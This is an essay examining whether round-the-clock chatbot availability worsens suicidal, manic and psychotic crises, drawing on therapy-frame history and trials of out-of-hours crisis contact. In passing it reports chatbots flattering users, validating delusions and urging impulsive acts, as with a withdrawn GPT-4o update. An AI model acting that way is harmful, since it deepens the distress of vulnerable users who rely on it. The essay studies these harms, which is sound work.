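# Does the constant availability of conversational AI worsen mental health crises?

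## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Conversational AI programs, commonly called chatbots, converse with people in everyday language, by text or by voice. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review, defines a chatbot broadly as a program designed to mimic human conversation. Chatbots have been linked with therapy since the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which followed fixed rules to pick key words out of what a person typed and turn them into open questions, much as a psychotherapist might. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini instead run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can produce natural-sounding replies on almost any subject. Their makers sell them mainly as general assistants, but in surveys gathered in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based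 chatbots* (2026), between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to them for mental health.

The claim is that the constant availability of chatbots makes mental health crises worse. A therapist typically sees a patient for about an hour, whereas a chatbot replies within seconds at any hour and continues for as long as the user does.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a mental health crisis as a moment when psychological distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. Suicidal thoughts, self-injury or an inability to function often accompany it. The claim concerns suicidal crises, mania and psychosis. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood, in which the person feels little need for sleep. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, with hallucinations, disordered thought or delusions. A delusion is a false belief held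 with conviction despite strong evidence against it, such as the belief that passing aircraft are inserting thoughts into one's head.

Press reports often speak of "AI psychosis", but the label is loose. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told Hart (2025), in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, that the cases mostly involve delusions rather than the full range of psychotic symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, treats the term as a description, not an established diagnosis. The claim also depends on the type of crisis, since constant availability could worsen one and help with another. Someone in a manic episode has the energy to talk until dawn and might be better off if the conversation stopped, while someone with suicidal thoughts may badly need an answer at that hour.

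### Three measures of availability

"Always available" covers three things that researchers can measure separately: when a person can reach the service, how long one conversation lasts, and how much the person uses the service in total over weeks.

Time of night, conversation length and total use can easily vary independently. A woman who wakes at three each night and types for ten minutes has short conversations and low total use, but she may lose sleep because of the hour. A man who talks to a chatbot for six hours every Sunday afternoon has very long conversations but loses no sleep. Averages don't reveal such patterns. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in October 2026 that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).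 The average describes total use and the 2% figure describes single sessions, but neither shows whether teenagers used it at night.

Each measure also has its own suspected route to harm. Late-night use may disrupt sleep. In long conversations, chatbots tend to become less reliable. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that Microsoft temporarily capped session length in 2023 after long conversations with its Bing chatbot strayed from the intended tone, and that OpenAI has acknowledged weaker safeguards in longer exchanges. Use over weeks matters because some crises develop gradually. Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists and researchers in London and Aarhus, describe a minority of users who slide towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single message that marks the turn. OpenAI concedes that signs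 of risk can be scattered across otherwise ordinary conversations. Ending every conversation after an hour would do little to prevent this gradual decline if the user could start a new one straight away.

### Availability is not flattery

Much of the public worry about chatbots concerns sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. That is a fault in the content of the replies, and a chatbot could have it even if it were available for only a few hours a day.

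Two hypothetical chatbots differ in candor and availability. The candid one is always available, never flatters users, and corrects them when they are wrong. The flattering one agrees with almost everything but is available only from five to six in the afternoon.

The candid chatbot could still do harm without saying anything false or dangerous. A user sliding into mania might talk to it all night about business plans, despite its objections. Another might go over the end of a marriage for five hours and get a fair and kind reply every time. Someone frightened of illness could ask forty times whether a headache means a tumour, get forty honest answers, and still be just as afraid. Morrin and colleagues make the same point about real chatbots. They say that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people can develop without any overtly unsafe text, and may come before a serious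 breakdown.

The flattering chatbot, if available for only an hour a day, would do harm in a different way. In that hour it could still agree with a man that his neighbours are poisoning him, or that he no longer needs his medication. But it could not keep him up until dawn, and he might hear a different view from somebody else during the other 23 hours.

This distinction determines which evidence is relevant. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of a medical centre in Tennessee and found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They classed 18 of the 28 as cases of amplification, in which the chatbot made existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas. This is evidence about flattery, but almost no evidence about availability, because none of their categories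 covers the time of day or the length of a conversation. The Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan addresses availability more directly. "Time seems to be the single biggest factor," she told Hart, describing people who spend hours every day with their chatbots. But that is a clinician's impression, and people who spend longer with a chatbot also read more of what it writes, so the content could be causing the harm.

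Real products mix the two faults. If a chatbot grows more agreeable as a conversation lengthens, a service that never ends the conversation will also produce more flattery. Making the model steadier would address that part of the harm without closing the service at night. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its newer models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had picked for their difficulty. Steadier models would weaken the case for closing times, though they wouldn't help someone who is harmed simply by staying awake to use the service.

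### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument for limiting availability has five premises.

1. **Clinicians limit contact for the patient's good.** The fixed arrangements of therapy, which therapists call the therapeutic frame, would have to benefit the patient and not merely protect the therapist's evenings.
2. **Sleep loss triggers mania and psychosis.** It would have to help bring the episode on. If poor sleep were only an early symptom, protecting sleep would not prevent much.
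3. **Prolonged rumination worsens crises.** Rumination is repetitive thinking about one's distress, its causes and its meaning, without moving to a solution. The premise requires that more of it makes a crisis deeper or longer.
4. **Always-open chatbots cause more lost sleep and more rumination in people at risk.** The comparison is with what those people would otherwise do. Someone awake at three without a chatbot may scroll through videos, or lie in the dark and worry.
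5. **Limits would interrupt this without doing greater harm.** A person who meets a closed chatbot would have to stop, and not just open a rival's, and the closing itself would have to be safe.

Constant availability can worsen crises only if the fourth premise holds, together with at least one of the two about sleep and rumination. Clinicians' practice supports the claim only by analogy, because late-night chatbot use could still be harmful even if therapists limit their hours purely for their own sake. The last premise concerns the remedy, and a reader may accept that availability does damage but reject every proposed limit.

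Having a chatbot end the conversation calls for some caution. Morrin and colleagues note that patients tend to do worse when therapy ends early or against their wishes, and that an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. They see this as a reason to test how a chatbot should end a conversation before assuming that stopping is safe, not as proof that any particular chatbot rule does harm.

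The claim compares a chatbot that is always available with the same chatbot when its availability is limited, which is a narrower question than whether chatbots in general are good or bad for people in crisis. Very little of the published evidence compares constant with limited availability.

### The case for an open door

The rival argument is that a chatbot's constant availability helps people in crisis. Crises happen at night, when clinics have closed and friends are asleep, and someone in crisis at four in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to.

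This matters in practice because help is scarce even during the day. Ajmani and colleagues cite estimates that 12.8 million adults in the United States seriously considered suicide in 2023, and that half of the adults who need mental health services never receive treatment. Crisis lines answer at night, and the studies that Ajmani and colleagues review find that they reduce immediate risk, but few people call when a website or search engine merely shows them the number. In their survey of 53 people who had used a chatbot during a crisis, respondents said they turned to it because they could not reach a professional or because they feared burdening someone. At night, a person with that fear may find it easier to write to a chatbot than to wake a friend.

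The survey by Ajmani and colleagues cannot show that the chatbot left these people better off, because it had no comparison group. It also recruited only people who had already used a chatbot in a crisis, through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America. The 16 mental health experts they interviewed said that contact with other people is essential in managing a crisis, which suggests judging a night-time chatbot partly by whether it leads the user back to other people. Still, the rival argument points to a real harm, since a limit that protects one user's sleep may shut out another who has no other help, and the service may not be able to tell the two apart.

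### How many people, and why the numbers do not show cause

The best-known figures on scale come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of a crisis. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted those estimates into head counts, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from December 2026. The last column below applies the old shares to the new total, so it is accurate only if the shares have not changed.

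| Sign in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

OpenAI warned that the estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The counts also include false positives, which are hard to avoid when a condition is rare. Suppose that 500 users in a million are psychotic or manic, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag 450 real cases and about 500 mistaken ones.

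A newer figure from hospital records is much smaller. The 28 patients Bergson and colleagues found were among 215,712 people in mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, or 0.013%. The resemblance to OpenAI's estimates, which they describe as convergence, means little because the two counts measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause. The hospital team counted patients whose clinicians recorded, at any point in more than three years, that a chatbot had made a psychosis worse, so its count would miss patients whom nobody asked about chatbots.

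That gap in the records also affects other counts. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) describes a search of records from nearly 54,000 patients that found worsened delusions and possible worsening of mania and suicidal thoughts. Such notes became more frequent over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that part of the increase probably reflects greater awareness among staff, and that many more cases have likely gone undetected.

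Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show that availability made anyone worse. Roughly one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with a billion users will have many in crisis, whatever its effect on them.

Reverse causation is also possible, meaning that illness causes the heavy or late use. A man entering a manic episode sleeps three hours a night, feels full of ideas and wants to share them, and at four in the morning only a chatbot is available to reply. His records would show chatbot use climbing for two weeks before a hospital admission, just as they would if the chatbot had made him ill. The order of events doesn't show which caused the other, because an episode usually begins well before anyone diagnoses it.

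Something else may also cause both the illness and the late-night use. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* explains that psychosis often starts after a trigger in someone with an underlying vulnerability. A trigger such as a breakup or first use of a strong drug can also leave a person awake and wanting to talk. Shah and Morrin (2026) report a case like this in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. They attribute the patient's episode to drugs, although the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions.

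The most striking result in the Tennessee records has more than one possible explanation, for the same reason. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in the illness may be especially vulnerable to harm from chatbots. Alternatively, people whose minds have just started racing may seek out chatbots more, and doctors may ask new patients more questions about what changed.

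Reverse causation does not refute the claim, since the influence could run both ways. Mania could keep a person awake, the chatbot could give them a reason to stay up longer, and the lost sleep could worsen the mania. Measuring how much the chatbot contributes requires timestamped records. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Morrin and colleagues also propose measuring how people sleep after a conversation and running supervised experiments on different ways for a chatbot to disengage. If such an experiment assigned closing times at random, a user's state of mind would not affect whether their chatbot closed at midnight.

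## Why therapists limit the time they give

The argument's first premise is that the therapeutic frame benefits the patient. *The Interplay of Frame and Process in the Work of Symbolisation*, published in Psychoanalysis Downunder, lists some of the frame's parts: appointment times, fees (including those for cancelled sessions), the number of sessions a week, holiday breaks and a consistent consulting room. The frame also covers contact between sessions, because a therapist is not available at all hours. Marion Milner described the frame in 1952 as a boundary that separates therapy from the patient's other relationships, according to The Psychologist (2023), the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

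In *The Element of Time in Psychotherapy* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the psychiatrist Dr Perman describes ending each 45-minute appointment by telling the patient that it is time to stop for today. The wording refers to the time limit they agreed on at the start, so the patient need not think the session is ending because of the last thing they said.

### From Freud's leased hour to the 50-minute session

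In *On Beginning the Treatment*, Freud (1913) advised psychoanalysts to lease each patient a definite hour of the working day, which the patient paid for whether or not they came. His reason was partly financial, since under a looser rule patients missed so many sessions that the doctor's livelihood was in danger. He also saw a clinical benefit, because once patients had to pay for missed hours, the accidents that had kept them away stopped happening, and the work no longer broke off just when it was becoming important.

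Freud's rules set fixed session times, but he saw most patients six days a week. He thought that even the Sunday break did slight harm, which he and his colleagues jokingly called the "Monday crust". He warned that with fewer sessions, treatment could lose touch with what was happening in the patient's life. He gave some patients more than an hour a day because they needed most of an hour before they began to talk openly. His paper therefore supports keeping predictable hours but offers little support for limiting their number.

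According to *Framework of the psychoanalytic treatment*, an entry in the online encyclopedia No Subject, analysts began to study what the frame (the fixed conditions of treatment) does only after the Second World War, and Freud had often adopted parts of it for circumstantial or personal reasons. In 1967, José Bleger described the frame as a set of constants within which the changing process of therapy takes place. Donald Winnicott thought that analysts express love for a patient through their interest, and hatred by insisting on the schedule and the fee. The French analyst Jacques Lacan gave up fixed session lengths, and his sessions could last for hours or end after a few minutes. American guidelines call for at least four 50-minute sessions a week, while the norm among French members of the International Psychoanalytic Association is three 45-minute sessions.

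The 50-minute hour probably began as a convenience. In *The big issue*, an article from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, Brett Kahr, a psychotherapist and historian of psychoanalysis, says that Freud's sessions seem to have lasted 55 minutes and that nobody knows quite where the 50-minute version started. The article's explanation is that it let therapists begin on the hour and rest for ten minutes between clients.

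Payment has also shaped session length. According to the podcast PsychEducation, American health insurers divided therapy in 2013 into brief, medium and long sessions, each with its own billing code. Twofold, a company that analysed 652,956 recorded sessions, found that the number of sessions jumps at 53 minutes, where the best-paid code begins and the fee rises by 15 to 25%. But it found no dip at 51 and 52 minutes, which it would have expected if therapists were stretching sessions to reach the threshold.

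The little research on session length has not shown that 50 minutes works better than other lengths. BACP describes a 1976 study that compared 30 minutes twice a week, an hour once a week and two hours once a fortnight. Outcomes did not differ, though clients preferred having more time to talk. In a 1996 study, students who had eight 30-minute sessions did as well as students who had eight 50-minute ones. Limits may still help patients even if therapists adopted them for their own convenience, but the case for limits has to rest on that benefit to patients.

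### Which reasons carry over to a machine

One reason therapists give for limiting contact is that patients need time between sessions to try things out. Sarah Worley-James, a counsellor at Cardiff University, told BACP that she finds fortnightly sessions best for most of her private clients, because a week is too short for them to think over what came up and test new ways of acting. Lacan ended sessions abruptly for a related reason. According to LacanOnline, a session that ends too neatly can stop the thinking that the patient should be doing before the next one.

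This reason also applies to chatbots, because it depends on how people learn, not on who is helping them. But the gap between sessions can be short. *Understanding Veterans' Perceived Improvement in PTSD Treatment* describes a two-week programme for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that gave veterans two 50-minute sessions a day, each followed by an hour for homework. A chatbot user could also stop for an hour to practise, but would have to choose to, whereas the veterans' timetable required it.

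Psychoanalytic writers add that waiting itself is good for the patient. Govrin (2025) observes in *Beyond the black box* that patients often feel disappointed or angry that sessions end and that the therapist is not always available. These feelings tend to echo early experiences of being let down. Working through them with the therapist helps the patient tolerate absence and delay, which users cannot practise with a chatbot that answers at once.

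Limiting a chatbot's hours would restore only part of this. A patient who was furious about the therapist's holiday can say so when the therapist returns, and the two can talk about it. A chatbot that closed at midnight would also frustrate its users, but they would not necessarily get to talk about that frustration afterward. Kahr stresses reliability more than absence. He says that many patients could not trust the people who raised them, and that a therapist who keeps a consistent schedule comforts them. A chatbot that always answers is at least reliable in that sense.

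Therapists also worry about dependence. Freud wrote that in his early years he could hardly persuade patients to stay, and that later he had to work hard to make them leave. He also treated some people without charge for about ten years, and concluded that a patient who pays nothing loses a strong motive for finishing. An extra hour with a chatbot costs nothing on a flat monthly subscription, so this concern may apply more strongly to chatbots than to therapists.

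Frequent contact does not always weaken people, though. *The multi-level outcome study of psychoanalysis for chronically depressed patients* describes an earlier trial in which patients with early trauma responded especially well to high-frequency psychoanalytic therapy. Clinicians thought these patients were more likely than those who came less often to regain trust in others and a sense of agency. The researchers noticed the pattern only after the trial, so the finding is tentative.

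The reason most relevant to crises is that limits keep strong emotion manageable. Govrin argues that patients feel safe enough to explore frightening material when sessions begin and end at consistent times. Some of Worley-James's clients ask for a longer gap after a session in which they brought up a lot. Jodie Cariss, founder of the London therapy service Self Space, told BACP that some clients find 50 minutes completely overwhelming and find it easier to start with 30.

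Someone who begins to describe an assault to a chatbot at one in the morning has no session limit, and the conversation can grow more upsetting for as long as they keep typing. The risk comes from the person's own state, so it remains when the helper is a machine. However, a fixed time limit is a crude remedy. Some of Freud's patients took most of an hour to open up, and a 50-minute limit would have stopped them just as they began.

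Therapists also limit contact to protect themselves from exhaustion. In the 1996 study, the shorter sessions did the students no harm, but most of the therapists found it more stressful to see two clients in an hour without a break. Software does not tire, so it doesn't need this protection, but it may also miss a useful warning that fatigue can give a therapist. Govrin describes a patient, "Rebecca", who copied the therapist's appearance and speech and sent a stream of gifts and emails. Govrin felt foggy and withdrawn in her sessions, and came to see this as a sign that she was leaving no distance between them. After they talked about it, she gradually began to treat the therapist as a separate person. A chatbot's makers would have to detect excessive contact another way, such as by counting messages or hours.

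### Lipson's "too available" argument

Josh Lipson argues in *The hard problem of AI therapy* that a chatbot would fail as a therapist because it would be "too available". He thinks this would hold even if it matched the best human therapist, avoided sycophancy and kept therapy separate from its other uses, which he grants might one day happen. Lipson is a psychotherapist and a postdoctoral fellow at Emory University, and he admits that he has every incentive to reject AI therapists.

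1. Every established form of therapy takes place in limited time. Most patients get 45 or 50 minutes a week, people in psychoanalysis perhaps three to five hours, and people in intensive programmes one or two dozen, mostly in groups. Even therapists who take coaching calls during a crisis guard their time.
2. Therapy is supposed to equip people to live more skilfully, not to make them dependent for life. They can absorb only so much insight without breaks in which to digest and practise it.
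3. A chatbot sets no such limit, since about $20 a month buys as much conversation as the user wants.
4. If the help is good, people will crave it, and few will have the willpower to take a little and then wait a week.
5. They will therefore come to rely on it for comfort and do less of their own reflecting, and relationships with other people will begin to seem inefficient.

Lipson also thinks people value a therapist partly because her time is scarce. He doubts the market will lead to limits on conversational AI, since companies have no reason to restrict use when additional use costs them almost nothing, and users are unlikely to pay extra for a service that does less.

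Human therapists have to sleep and see other patients, so there has never been an unlimited therapy to compare with the ordinary kind. The fact that every established therapy has limits therefore can't show that the limits make therapy work. Lipson's point about digesting insight is more persuasive, though the veterans' programme shows that an hour may sometimes be enough.

The prediction that people will not ration themselves can be tested. OpenAI's average of under 15 minutes a day for teenagers suggests that most users do stop, at least in general use. Patients also limited themselves when Timothy Carey, a psychologist, let them book their own appointments at his National Health Service clinics in Scotland. They could come up to four times a week and book two hours in a row. Carey told BACP that missed appointments fell dramatically, and that some therapists worried about patients who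 came too little. But a clinic appointment takes a journey and part of a day, while a chatbot is already on the user's phone. Lipson's argument would also hold if only a minority of users could not stop.

Lipson's main example is an anxious person who asks a chatbot whether she handled an email badly. She feels better, asks again ten minutes later, and by the next day can tolerate less uncertainty than before. He expects this kind of reassurance-seeking to be much more common than psychosis involving chatbots. The harm he describes is a slow loss of coping skills, and the woman in his example sleeps well that night. His argument is therefore about how much people use a chatbot over weeks, and has little to do with the time of day they use it. Limiting a chatbot to one session a week would address his concern, but if that session were at three in the morning, the user would still lose a night's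 sleep.

Lipson values the days between sessions for what the patient does with them, but in Govrin's psychodynamic version, enduring the wait is itself part of the treatment. It teaches what Freud called the reality principle, the ability to accept that the world does not satisfy every wish at once. Govrin imagines Rebecca with an AI therapist that is available day and night and needs no distance from her, and predicts that it would feed her wish to merge with another person. Rebecca never used one, so this is a thought experiment, as Govrin acknowledges. Govrin adds that the prediction may reflect a lack of imagination and that an AI might help her in ways a human therapist cannot foresee.

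Neither writer rejects the argument that some help is better than none. Lipson accepts that a chatbot may be a slight improvement for people who could not otherwise get therapy, and Govrin accepts AI in a supplementary role.

### Does more frequent therapy do harm?

Trials have mostly found that patients who see their therapist more often do better, whereas we might expect them to do worse if limits on contact were good for patients in general. In the original manual for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test and change unhelpful thoughts, treatment starts with two sessions a week. In the manual for interpersonal psychotherapy (IPT), which works on a patient's relationships, sessions are weekly. *The effects of once- versus twice-weekly sessions on psychotherapy outcomes in depressed patients* (Bruijniks, Lemmens and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised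 trial to compare the two frequencies directly for depression.

A trial assigned 200 adults at nine Dutch mental health centres to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or interpersonal psychotherapy (IPT), either once or twice a week. Each patient could have up to 20 sessions of 45 minutes. The twice-weekly patients were scheduled for their first 16 sessions in eight weeks, and the weekly patients in sixteen. Six months after the start, the twice-weekly patients scored 3.85 points lower on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire with a maximum score of 63, where higher scores mean worse depression. Sixteen of them had dropped out, compared with 32 of the weekly patients. In CBT, 60% of the twice-weekly patients had improved by at least nine points, compared with 44% of the weekly patients. In IPT, the figures were 53% and 32%.

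*Long-term outcomes of once weekly v. twice weekly sessions* (Bruijniks, Hollon and colleagues, 2024) followed the same patients for two years and found that the advantage did not last.

| Months after the start | Advantage of twice-weekly sessions, in points | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.85 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 9 | 3.17 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.09 | No |
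| 24 | 1.46 | 0.15 | No |

Relapse rates did not differ significantly either. More than a third of the patients gave no score at two years, so the trial could easily have missed a small difference. Still, more frequent sessions seem to have helped people sooner without leaving them worse off later. There was also little sign of dependence, since 53% of the twice-weekly patients went on to further mental health treatment, compared with 47% of the weekly ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

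Part of the early benefit may have come from patients attending more sessions. *Cost-effectiveness of twice-weekly versus once-weekly sessions* (Bosmans, Bruijniks and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 16.5 sessions in the twice-weekly group and 14.7 in the weekly group. But in the original analysis, adjusting for the number of sessions did not change the result.

Sessions can be even closer together without making treatment less effective. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of 7-Day Intensive and Standard Weekly Cognitive Therapy*, Ehlers, Hackmann and colleagues (2014) tested therapy for PTSD in 121 patients. Some had it daily for about a week and others weekly for three months, with up to 20 hours in total either way, according to *Effects of psychotherapies for posttraumatic stress disorder on sleep disturbances*. Psychiatric News' *Intensive CBT for PTSD Found Effective* (2014)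 reports that 73% of the intensive group and 77% of the weekly group recovered. Among patients who had weekly supportive therapy, 43% recovered, compared with 7% of those on a waiting list.

Holding therapy sessions closer together seems to matter more than adding hours. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* summarises an analysis of many depression trials by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues. The analysis linked moving from one to two sessions a week with an effect size 0.45 larger when the number of sessions was held constant. It found no significant link between total contact time and results. *Evaluating changes in negative posttrauma cognition as a mechanism of PTSD severity* reports that two intensive PTSD programmes for veterans gave equivalent results, although one provided 104 hours of activities and the other 67.

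In a trial closer to crisis care, longer treatment did not help either. The 240 participants had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and often self-harm, and received either six or twelve months of dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for managing intense feelings. *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders* reports no difference in symptoms or quality of life between the two groups. The trial was too small to show whether the extra six months affected suicide attempts.

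These results count against the idea that frequent contact is harmful in itself, but they don't apply to unlimited contact. Each patient in the Dutch trial had at most 20 sessions of 45 minutes, or 15 hours in total. A person who talks to a chatbot for six hours a night passes that total on the third night. Going from 45 to 90 minutes a week may well help someone whom 40 hours a week would harm, and none of these trials tested that much contact.

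Bruijniks and colleagues suspect that twice-weekly sessions helped more because the average gap between sessions fell from nine days to under five, so patients remembered more of what they had learned in the last one. This suggests that someone who already talks to a chatbot every day would gain little from even more frequent contact. The Dutch patients were also following a structured treatment with a trained therapist, which is quite different from going over the same worry with a chatbot all night. The trial excluded anyone at acute risk of suicide, so it did not test frequent contact on people in a suicidal crisis.

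## Trials of help at any hour

The therapy trials varied how often patients had scheduled sessions. Other trials randomly assigned some patients to out-of-hours contact (access to a clinician or helpline outside scheduled sessions and office hours) and compared them with patients who didn't have it. The helpers were human. The patients were mostly people who self-harm or have attempted suicide, so these trials are far more relevant to suicidal crises than to mania or psychosis.

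### Dutch therapists on call

Schema therapy is a long treatment for personality disorders that targets self-defeating patterns of thought and feeling, which often begin in childhood. Its founders believed that patients with borderline personality disorder need to be able to call their therapist between sessions when in crisis. Speaking to the therapist then might weaken a patient's belief that nobody really cares. Many therapists disliked the idea because they worried about the burden and blurred boundaries, and some withdrew from a pilot study because of it, according to the trial protocol, *Implementation of outpatient schema therapy for borderline personality disorder* (2009). Nobody had tested whether the calls made any difference.

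Nadort, Arntz and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Implementation of outpatient schema therapy … with versus without crisis support*, a trial with 62 patients at eight Dutch mental health centres. They randomly assigned half of the therapists at each centre to take crisis calls outside office hours. After 18 months, 42% of all the patients had recovered. Patients whose therapists took these calls did not differ from the others in the severity of their borderline symptoms or on any other measure.

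The three-year results in Nadort's doctoral thesis, *Wild at heart and weird on top* (2012), were much the same. The recovery rate was 48% among patients who could call out of hours and 50% among the others. Treatment and other costs came to €26,533 per patient with the calls and €23,989 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients who could call also did not rate their relationship with the therapist higher over the first 18 months, although the calls were meant to work partly by making patients feel cared for.

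Most patients used the calls sparingly. The 31 who had access made an average of 23 out-of-hours calls each over three years, but half made ten or fewer, and nine never called. One patient called more than a hundred times. Some therapists were glad to offer the calls and found them little trouble, while others found them too heavy a burden.

Nadort recommends removing out-of-hours calls from schema therapy, arguing that any benefit is probably small. But the trial was large enough to detect only a medium or large effect, and its recovery figures are very imprecise. The odds ratio for recovery, where 1 means no difference between the groups, had a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4.2. All the patients also had two therapy sessions a week in the first year, so the trial tested what night-time calls add to an already intensive treatment, which is a very different situation from having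 only a chatbot.

### A French hotline

*The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors* (Buronfosse, Robin and colleagues, 2024) describes a French trial with a more favourable result. The trial recruited 315 patients with borderline personality disorder at nine centres. Usual treatment was a monthly appointment with a psychiatrist and a weekly one with a psychologist. For a year, 162 randomly chosen patients could also call a hotline at any hour. The seven psychologists who answered had training in dialectical behaviour therapy and at least a year of supervised practice. Patients carried a card telling them to call as soon as they felt tension or anxiety that could lead to self-harm.

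Over the year, patients with the hotline attempted suicide an average of 0.41 times, compared with 1.18 for the others. They injured themselves without intending to die an average of 0.90 times, compared with 9.5.

But the share of patients who attempted suicide at least once was almost the same, at 28.9% with the hotline and 30.6% without it. With the hotline, 28 patients made about 40 attempts in total, and without it, 26 patients made about 100. If the hotline worked, it prevented further attempts by people who had already made one that year.

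Chance could also explain much of the gap, because a few people who attempt suicide very often can raise a whole group's average. Before the trial, patients without the hotline had averaged about four attempts and those with it about three, but that difference was not statistically significant. A few extreme cases can affect the self-injury averages even more. Among patients without the hotline, the standard deviation was 30, more than three times the average, so some must have reported very high numbers.

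Buronfosse and colleagues also could not follow up 131 of the trial's patients, or 41.6%, and compared only the 182 who remained, which they call a per-protocol analysis. Random assignment makes two groups similar at the outset, but they may differ once two in five patients have left. The losses were about equal in both groups, and the patients who left resembled those who stayed in most respects, but nobody knows how many attempts the missing patients made. Hospital admissions and emergency visits did not differ significantly between the groups, which is surprising if attempts really fell by two-thirds.

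Only 34% of the patients with access to the hotline ever called it, but 52% had thought about calling, and 75% said that its availability had helped them avoid harming themselves. Buronfosse and colleagues suggest that working out what to say can help a person think through the crisis, sometimes enough that they no longer need to call. If so, availability could help even without a conversation. But they also suggest that patients may need to have called once before the hotline can help them, and they did not report results separately for callers and non-callers.

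### Green cards after self-harm

British hospitals had tried a simpler version decades earlier, giving patients who had harmed themselves a green card for quick access to a psychiatrist on call. In 1993, Morgan and Jones reported in *Secondary Prevention of Non-Fatal Deliberate Self-Harm* that, among people who had harmed themselves for the first time, those offered the card had significantly fewer episodes of self-harm or serious threats of it a year later, and made far fewer demands on medical services. Because the measure combined acts with threats, it does not show how far self-harm itself fell.

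A much larger trial did not confirm the benefit. In *Crisis telephone consultation for deliberate self-harm patients*, Evans, Morgan and colleagues (1999) studied 827 patients admitted to hospital after a first or repeat episode of self-harm, and offered emergency telephone support to a randomly chosen group. Six months later, the odds of repeated self-harm were 1.2 times as high in that group, but the confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 1.75, so the offer may have made no difference. It seemed to help first-time patients, while patients with a history of self-harm repeated it more often when offered support, but Evans and colleagues called these subgroup results speculative.

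By twelve months, the benefit for first-time patients had almost disappeared. Among patients with a history of self-harm, 30.9% of those with the card had harmed themselves again, compared with 22.5% of those without it. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and there was only weak evidence that the card affected the two kinds of patient differently.

In the first six months, only 70 of the 417 patients who had a card telephoned, most of them just once. The odds of repeating self-harm were nearly five times as high among those who called as among those who did not. This could be another case of reverse causation, since people who already feel suicidal have more reason to call. Calling may also have left some patients worse off because they felt rejected by the doctor who answered, often a junior one.

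French researchers later designed a trial that treated first-time and repeat patients differently. Their card copied the British one, according to the protocol, *ALGOS*. People who had attempted suicide for the first time received the card, with a number they could call at any hour. People with earlier attempts instead received a call from a psychologist 10 to 21 days after their latest attempt, and some also received postcards. The trial enrolled 1,040 patients at 23 hospitals. Within six months, 12.8% of those offered help had attempted suicide again, compared with 17.2% of the others, but this main comparison was inconclusive.

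Messiah, Notredame and colleagues (2019), in *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm*, reanalysed the data separately for first-time and repeat patients. The table shows these results beside the British ones. "Repeated" means further self-harm in the British trial and another suicide attempt in the French one.

| Patients | Help offered | Repeated, with help | Repeated, usual care |
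|---|---|---|---|
| British, first-time, 12 months | Card | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| British, repeat, 12 months | Card | 30.9% | 22.5% |
| French, first-time, 13–14 months | Card | 9.8% | 19.5% |
| French, repeat, 13–14 months | Call, postcards or both | 28.3% | 28.3% |

The French card seems to have halved further attempts among first-time patients. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that the main result was inconclusive, which makes a chance finding more likely. The trial also can't show whether a card works less well for repeat patients, because the researchers planned to give them something else. Eighteen repeat patients received a card by mistake, and six of them attempted suicide again within six months, but this group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

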